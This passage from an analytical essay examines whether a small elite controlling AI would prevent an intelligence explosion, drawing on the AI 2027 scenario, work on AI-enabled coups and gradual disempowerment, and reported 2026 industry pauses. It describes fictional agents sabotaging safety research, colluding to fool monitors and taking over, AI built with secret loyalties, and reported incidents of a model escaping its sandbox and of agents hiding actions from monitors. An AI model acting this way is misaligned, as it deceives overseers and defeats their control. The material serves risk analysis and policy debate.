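How much the delay protects everyone else depends on how much the leader can achieve in four months. At today's pace, that is usually one better generation of models. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and open-weight developers still matched every advance four months later, they would be 40 months of today's progress behind, about the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026. The actual gap in capability would probably be larger than this comparison suggests, because progress during those years was slower on average than it is now.

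The gap would grow for four months and then stop. In the first month after the speedup, the leader would make ten months' worth of progress, while the followers, who would not yet have reached the speedup, would make one. That would put them 13 months behind, up from four. They would be 22 months behind after two months, 31 after three and 40 after four.

This assumes that the followers also speed up. If they stayed at today's pace, the gap would keep widening for as long as the leader was faster. The table shows both cases in months of progress at today's pace.

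| Leader's pace | Gap if followers match each advance four months later | Gap after one year if followers keep today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ten times as fast | 40 months | 112 months |

The actual outcome would probably lie between the two columns. Open-weight models good enough to do AI research would also speed up the followers, though those with fewer chips would gain less. Followers also learn from what the leaders publish, and can train their models on answers from the leaders' models. A company that kept its best models to itself, and its methods secret for the reasons McCandlish gave, would deprive them of both. Restricting access for safety could therefore keep followers behind for longer, and the restriction is effective because they are behind.

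A smaller version of this change may already have happened. If the other leading developers have roughly doubled their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, a four-month lag now means missing about as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

A large lead might still be temporary. If the leader's progress returned to today's pace and followers stayed four months behind, the gap in capability would shrink to its original size in about four months. But in the meantime the leader could do something irreversible, such as seizing power, and catching up would not help the followers much if they were no longer free to use what they had built.

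For now, the first premise is true of the newest and strongest models, although several competing groups control them and each model stays exclusive for only a few months. It is false of models slightly behind the frontier, which people all over the world can run as they like. If AI development accelerated sharply, the premise would become much more accurate, because models a few months old would no longer be powerful by comparison. But the elite, like Bostrom's singleton, would then depend on the growth it is supposed to prevent. If the leading group stopped development instead, it would start to lose its exclusive position. If the delay Epoch AI estimated still held, anyone with enough hardware could run a model as good as the group's best public one within about four months.

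## The AI 2027 scenario: a small committee in command, or no one

A group that leads in AI development has a strong reason to keep going, because it loses its lead if it stops. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. *AI 2027* has two endings, both of which include an intelligence explosion. In one, the committee keeps racing and AI systems take over the world. In the other, the committee slows down, makes its AI obedient and ends up commanding a superintelligence.

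### How the committee comes to exist

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents helps build the next, and OpenBrain finds better training methods faster and faster.

| Date in the story | Best system | Speed of research into methods, compared with people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
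| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

Methods account for only about half of AI progress in the story. The other half comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so the tenfold speedup in methods in June makes overall progress about five times as fast. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 and making a year's worth of progress in methods every week.

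OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and Chinese spies, who steal the model in February 2027. By the autumn, China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain.

OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-4 is more capable and no longer reasons in a form that Agent-3 or any human can read. Researchers still find warning signs, though none of them is proof. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been putting effort into sabotaging the work. Tools that examine its internal activity suggest that it often considers deceiving people and taking over. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company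 leaders and government officials. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain still has a monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it, and Agent-4, the best of the older models doing the monitoring, is colluding with Agent-5.

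Agent-5 shows the committee evidence that encourages trust and withholds evidence that would cause alarm, so it never has to break out. It gives officials excellent advice and promises the armed forces weapons that can match China's. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but people almost always accept what it recommends. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the AI systems in this ending kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres.

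### The slowdown ending

In *AI 2027*, if two members change their votes, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another because they cannot agree on a false story. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

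Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. It is less capable, speeding up research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It still has goals that its developers didn't intend, but it cannot plot much without someone noticing. Researchers use it to work out better training methods, which produce Safer-2, a trustworthy model whose reasoning people can also read. Safer-2 helps to develop and supervise Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence.

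Power becomes more concentrated. The president uses emergency economic powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The committee now has between 10 and 20 members, about half technology executives and half officials, including the president. Every member can read all the other members' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

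The committee allows a fair election in 2028, and both parties get the same help from the AI. Poverty disappears, and most people live comfortably on a basic income. But even the richest people have less power than the "tiny circle" who control the AIs. AI 2027 says this arrangement cannot last. It considers two outcomes plausible: the committee gives up its power, perhaps first to Congress, or it uses the AI to end democracy. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which overstates the second, because the committee may still give up its power.

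### A delay of four months

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who commands it | Nobody, in practice | A committee of 10 to 20 people |
| What happens to everyone else | They die | They live well, with an uncertain political future |

Elite control determines who benefits from the intelligence explosion and who survives it, but it delays superintelligence by only about four months. In the slowdown ending, the people in command have good reasons to be careful, act on them, and keep control, as the elite-control objection predicts. They still don't prevent the explosion, because they fear that DeepCent will overtake them. By February 2028, Safer-3 is speeding up research by a factor of 200.

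Both endings contain a singularity in Chalmers's preferred sense. Under the common definition, the slowdown ending is a borderline case, because the AI obeys the committee's orders, but by April 2028 OpenBrain's technical staff can only sit at their screens while AI systems teach them what the systems have discovered. Safer-4 passes its safety tests, but AI systems wrote most of those tests. If the staff had made a mistake earlier, they could not find out until it was too late.

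China's leaders also form a small elite, and they lose control in both endings. In the slowdown ending, the more hopeful of the two, the US committee keeps command of its AI. China's leaders order DeepCent to use a safety method that seems unlikely to slow it down, and the method fails. They think they still control their AI, but it secretly offers to betray them to Safer-4 and later helps to overthrow them.

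Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend neither ending. In July 2026, they called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a deal of this kind bans runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. An agreement between rivals who can check on each other holds back the explosion in that scenario, and one group's command of its own AI wouldn't be enough to do so.

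### What a scenario can show

*AI 2027* is a story, so it is not evidence that its events will happen. It assumes that automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. If it had assumed that a shortage of compute would prevent one, the committee could not have caused one by voting for it. The story does show that elite control and an intelligence explosion are logically compatible. This refutes the claim that they exclude each other, but not the weaker claim that a real elite would probably prevent an explosion.

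The detail also makes the story as a whole less likely to be true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is useful even if any one of them is unlikely. The authors say their forecast through the end of 2026 has a much better basis than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. They also consider the slowdown ending optimistic about the technical side. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for the most likely way people might stay in control.

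*AI 2027*'s picture of OpenBrain dominating the American race looked wrong within a year. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Its scenario gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind.

### The authors' changing dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but each author's median forecast was somewhat later. They then moved their forecasts to later dates. The Irish Examiner reported an update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

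In 2026, the dates moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project shortened its timelines slightly in its next update.

METR's report on Anthropic caused a much bigger change. METR's estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speedup of this size had come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best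 human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In the scenario, it happens in August 2027.

The new forecast shares the uncertainties of METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions. Their forecast moved back by years and then forward by years within about twelve months, so it is not very precise, but they deserve credit for continuing to correct it in public.

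Another reader of the report, thezvi, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also reports a more alarming view from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. All these forecasts are about speed and give very little evidence about whether a committee would stay in command, which nobody has yet been able to test.

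### Taking power with obedient AI

Someone has to command the committee's superintelligence, and a few members of the committee fantasise about doing it alone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power by force usually needs help from many soldiers and officials, and enough of them may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

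- Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- A few people could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then trust and put to work throughout the government and the army.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

*AI 2027* also describes how a chief executive could turn open authority over an AI into secret loyalty. If the AI has to follow his orders, he could order it to make the next generation loyal only to him. The authors think this would probably be legal, so even an AI trained to obey the law might do it. The committee in the story therefore has rules against unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

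These routes are not inevitable. People who can make an AI loyal to one person can probably also make it refuse to help with a coup. But an elite that can keep command may use it against everyone else. Each route also gives the elite's members a reason to want more capable AI. For example, an elite that meant to rule through exclusive access would have to stay well ahead.

### How big a lead has to be

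The elite-control objection is most likely to hold if one elite has defeated all its rivals, because it would no longer have to race them and could stop AI development if it wanted to. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. He thinks the first project would probably gain one if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days or weeks. If it took decades, several projects could reach superintelligence at around the same time, and none would necessarily dominate.

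Katja Grace doubts that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world, because no earlier invention has given anyone such a large lead. *AI 2027* suggests how a short lead might be enough. When OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in methods each week, a rival two months behind trails by nearly nine years of ordinary progress. The one-month lag in the later scenario would amount to more than four years.

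But better methods may run out. AI 2027 gives an example in which human researchers would have reached the limits after another five to ten years. AI that worked a hundred times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and a rival two months behind would reach them two months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within those two months, and weapons and factories take time to build however good the designs are. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent but still doesn't win outright, and their AIs negotiate a treaty.

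If Grace is right, no elite can stop its rivals from continuing. But if a fast explosion gives one project a decisive advantage, the elite can stop its rivals only after much of the explosion has happened.

### Supervising a more capable agent

An elite might also lose command because it cannot tell whether its AI is obeying. Developers train a system by rewarding answers they approve of. They can reward correct answers when they are able to check them, as in much of mathematics and programming, but otherwise they reward answers that look correct, and a system can learn to produce these without being honest. In *AI 2027*, developers catch Agent-3 lying less often as training goes on, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

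Speed makes this worse, because people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, and hundreds of thousands of copies are working at once. The developers use Agent-2 to help, but it is less capable than Agent-3. Keeping agents within their instructions is difficult in reality too. In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the authority their operators had given them.

AI may also help its operators supervise it. The slowdown ending relies on each trusted system to supervise its more capable successor, so people do not have to supervise a superintelligence unaided. Unlike a manager with a human employee, supervisors can also copy an AI, erase its memory, and ask it the same question a thousand times to compare the answers. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 this way, even though Agent-4 is better than its questioners at AI research.

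This is a good reply, and it makes Good's condition easier to meet. People would not need the first ultraintelligent machine to tell them how to control it if they could learn how from weaker machines they already had reason to trust. But the first system in the chain must be trustworthy, and so must every later one. If each new system had a 95% chance of being trustworthy when its supervisor was, the chance that all ten in a series were trustworthy would be about 60%. An untrustworthy system might also cover for the next one, as Agent-4 does for Agent-5.

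The chain also takes time to build. OpenBrain gives up a lot of speed to create Safer-1, which it can do partly because the government gives it competitors' compute. Without that help, OpenBrain might have lost the race by supervising carefully.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that an elite could lose power even if every AI did exactly as its user asked. Its starting point resembles Kaczynski's point about superfluous people, but covers the economy and culture as well as the state. As AI replaces human work, there is less incentive for all three to serve people's interests. A company or government that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that let AI decide, so even leaders who saw the danger would be under pressure to do the same.

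Kulveit and colleagues add that the changes would reinforce one another. For instance, companies that employ few people could use their wealth to influence laws in favour of more automation. People could not easily rely on the state to correct the economy if the state depended on AI too. However, a state with no serious rivals would be under less pressure to delegate to AI, and voters might insist on keeping some decisions in human hands while they still had influence. In November 2026, critics accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning that it planned to let powerful AI take over from people. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's actual plan is to have no plan. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, having no plan could also lead to AI taking over.

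The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that ownership would not preserve power for long, even if owners kept collecting the profits whoever did the work. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held almost all the capital in most societies and also controlled politics. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats were ideally placed to dominate the new economy. But within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, in many countries peacefully.

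Millidge gives several reasons. Factories replaced farmland as the most profitable capital, and most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders found hard to invest in. Landlords knew how much a field could produce, so they could charge a farmer nearly all the surplus, but they couldn't judge what a factory might earn on the same land. Industrialists kept what they earned above the rent and reinvested it. In the same way, AI agents that traded on their own account could build wealth from whatever their human investors failed to capture.

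Small losses would add up. If the original owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they still hold about half of their original share after 69 rounds. If they keep only 50%, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happened historically, they hold less than 1% of it after seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share would shrink sooner. The owners could still get richer throughout, because a small share of an enormous economy can be worth more than a large share of today's.

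The aristocrats lost to other people, who could legally own factories. AI systems would need some way to hold property and act for themselves before they could replace human owners in the same way, and Millidge himself proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. His comparison also fits passive investors better than the founders of AI companies, who are more like the industrialists than the aristocrats.

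Founders are more exposed to another of his arguments, that managers usually have more power over a company than its investors do. He reasons that managers know more about the company and give it all their attention. The founders of companies such as Anthropic are managers as well as owners. If they left management to AI agents that worked faster and understood the business better, they would be in the same position as their shareholders, with a legal right to overrule decisions they could no longer follow.

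## The pauses of 2026: would the few hold back?

In 2026, managers at the leading AI companies could still stop a training run, and several times they did. Their decisions are the best evidence so far on the third premise of the elite-control objection, that the people in command will have reason to prevent runaway growth. A lasting decision to stop would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. But most of these pauses were short, and the companies usually stopped to repair something and then carry on.

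### What the companies stopped

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| September | OpenAI | Training with tools for its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
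| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and security |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the two-week pause to search its research systems for weaknesses and to extend its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some Astra training already met the new standards, while many other jobs had to wait for safer systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra six days later.

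The September pause was broader. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, OpenAI paused all training with tools for its most capable models after a model in training found a gap in its supposedly sealed environment. The model had sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. OpenAI said it would never resume training that model. A reviewer had acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't then stop automatically as it should have, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. The questions were harmless, but the delay shows that people who want to stop an AI system also need a reliable way to do it.

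The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, although OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety nonprofit, had wondered whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or just apply a "Band-Aid". Besides patching the original gap, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems before it restarted training, and repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

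During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about its safety. By 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz listed the latest models on his blog, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The public therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a new flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims the new model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

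GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Disobedience is a defect in a product, but customers will pay for skill at AI research, so a company can consistently shelve a model that disobeys and release one that has the skill that drives an intelligence explosion.

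### Anthropic's delay and its missing pledge

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's longest pause on 30 November. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that no incident prompted it. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, and better alignment, before training the next generation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

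The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the training begin. It concedes that the company probably moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the pause.

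Anthropic had weakened its commitments earlier, in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes stop anyway. However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes the company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

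### Days of delay from weeks of pause

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers keep finding better methods while the training run waits, so they can make up much of the lost time.

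Anthropic's other new measure targets the loop in Good's argument. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide margins of error.

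A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. If each generation of models takes 100 days to develop, 14 more days lengthen the cycle by 14%. If AI has cut the cycle to 10 days, the same wait more than doubles it. In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time, which prevents growth from heading towards infinity. But this works only if every significant improvement triggers the wait, and Anthropic decides which of its models count as advancing the frontier.

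### Two developers, each better off racing

Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University, argues in Mint that proposals to slow AI down may fail because of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose developers A and B each choose to pause or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each developer.

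| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had paused.

Neither developer has to be reckless or greedy for this to happen. Each can sincerely call for a joint pause while racing, so a chief executive's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that the company will slow down alone. A large lead changes the scores, because the leader can pause for a while without falling behind. Anthropic's February policy fits this logic.

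A regulator can remove the dilemma by fining developers that race. With a fine of 2 points, a lone racer scores 2 instead of 4, and two racers score −1 each, so pausing is better whatever the other developer does. Any fine above 1 point has this effect if the regulator catches everyone who races. Better inspection allows a smaller fine, which must be more than 10 points if the regulator catches one in ten racers but only more than 2 if it catches half.

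### Fear of ruin

The elite's own survival might also change the scores. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China carries three dangers. A country may lose the race, or the race may start a war. The third danger, which earlier arms races did not pose, is that humanity could lose control of the AI itself, which would ruin the winner along with everyone else.

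Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that hits both developers, and each scores it at −10. A lone racer then has a 90% chance of scoring 4 and a 10% chance of scoring −10, which averages 2.6. The other averages work the same way.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A −1, B 2.6 |
| **A races** | A 2.6, B −1 | A −0.1, B −0.1 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too. But if B races, A still does better by racing, because pausing would give up the benefits without removing the danger. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, so the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Fear of ruin can sustain an existing pause but may not be enough to start one.

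A developer might still stop alone if it thought its own participation made a disaster much more likely. If the chance were 10% with one racer and 20% with two, A would average −1.2 by joining the race and −1 by staying out. Amodei holds roughly the opposite view. In his account, Anthropic's founders believed that the overall risk could be lower with a careful company than without one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's presence at the front also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Whether a frightened but careful developer should join the race depends on which of them is right, and the companies' record cannot settle that, because nobody knows what the others would have done without Anthropic.

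### Why small numbers help

The elite-control objection is stronger here because a few developers can reach agreement more easily than many. If each has a 90% chance of keeping to a deal, two will both keep to it 81% of the time, but ten will all do so only 35% of the time. A few developers can also watch one another more closely, and each has more to lose if the deal collapses.

They also face the same choice repeatedly. In the first table, a developer that breaks a joint pause gains 1 point in that round, but loses 2 points in every later round if the other responds by racing from then on. It does better by keeping to the deal if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one in three. Ordinary competition between companies easily meets this condition. An intelligence explosion might not, because a developer that expected a single burst of progress to give it a decisive lead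 would have no reason to fear what its rivals did afterwards.

Amodei's other reason for hope is what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. If caution attracts talented staff and customers, a company that pauses alone loses less than it seems to. The argument is plausible for safety tests and published research, which a company can copy without slowing down much. It is less plausible for a long pause, during which ambitious researchers might leave for a company that is still training models.

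Investors have not clearly punished restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says pressure from investors and competitors is why Anthropic's delay is 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends.

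### From an open letter to an accord

The 2026 proposals differ in how far they would change these incentives. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a given country or worldwide. The letter's request is modest because it asks for tools rather than a pause. But the tools have to come first, because a country can't punish secret racing without some way of detecting it.

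In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave Amodei's own reasons for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

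He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step makes cheating easier to detect but attaches no penalty to it. Anthropic took this step on its own, which was sensible because being watched burdens a company much less than stopping. The other two steps require others to cooperate. By November, Amodei was asking for binding laws, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. He still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

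*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. So two of the strongest competitors publicly favoured limits on both of them, which is what two developers stuck in a race should want, based on the first table.

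The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is much weaker than a law. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. A company that broke it might lose some trust but would gain an advantage over the others. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development.

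A developer can warn about AI without committing to slow down. Common Dreams reports that in a November post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called on the whole industry to leave its "default path" and opposed a "handover" of society to AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Wang may well have been sincere, since a developer in the first table who prefers a joint pause still races until the scores change.

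### China and Washington

A law that bound only American companies would leave China free to race, which is Vinge's old objection. In Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei would combine domestic limits with controls on chip exports to make it harder for China to take advantage of an American slowdown. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he considers that lead too short and an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

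Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the second table suggests how both countries could end up in a race neither wanted. Each expects the other to race, prepares to do the same, and so confirms the other's fear. Talking might prevent this. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but an agreement on pace would also require each government to know how fast the other's companies are training new models, which the channel cannot show.

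American politicians disagree about whether to slow AI development at home. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Trump has promised not to slow AI down. The government could therefore supply the enforcement that the companies lack, or it could push them to go faster.

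### The case against slowing everyone

Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that no industry-wide slowdown is needed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A reasonable argument for this position is that the people who develop a model know most about its faults, and they can hold back a dangerous one without depriving the public of useful models from other companies. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is another example of a company holding back its own model.

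This works best when the danger comes from one faulty model and its developer would bear much of the blame. It works less well when the danger comes from the pace of research. Every company could test its models carefully and delay the faulty ones while still using AI to develop the next generation faster and faster. Because developers use unreleased models themselves, delaying a release may not slow the research at all.

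Basu thinks the United States should seek a global agreement but need not race ahead without one. He observes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. A rival with comparable AI might similarly make everyone safer. The comparison is limited because a government can deter another by threatening to retaliate, but that threat would not stop an AI system that neither controlled. Basu considers runaway agents less likely than a handful of very rich people using AI to set up a global dictatorship, and he proposes a special tax on their wealth to reduce their power. An elite without rivals would be best placed to halt AI development, but if Basu is right about monopolies, it would also be the elite that everyone else had most reason to fear.

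## Martin Ford's argument: mass unemployment would stop the singularity

An elite might also halt AI development unintentionally, by putting its own customers out of work. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford calls this the "technology paradox". He argues that fairly ordinary automation could ruin the economy before anyone built the machines a singularity requires.

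### The paradox step by step

Ford's argument has five steps:

1. Software and robots with narrow skills can do most routine jobs. They don't have to be strong AI, so they will arrive sooner.
2. Employers replace a large share of their workers, who cannot find other jobs.
3. People without wages buy less. People who still have jobs also buy less, because they are afraid of losing them and start to save.
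4. Businesses sell less and cut more jobs, which reduces spending again.
5. A singularity would take trillions of dollars of investment, and nobody will invest that much without customers who can pay for the results.

Ford concludes that technology "could essentially kill itself off". He expects this only if governments leave the economic system as it is.

The book's title comes from a thought experiment in which Ford imagines the world's consumers as about a billion lights floating through a tunnel. The brightness of each light represents that consumer's purchasing power. Businesses line the walls and compete to attract the lights. When machines take perhaps half of all jobs, many average lights go dim or disappear. The brightest lights, which represent business owners, get brighter at first because they pay less in wages. But sales fall as customers become fewer, and eventually the owners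 lose their wealth too.

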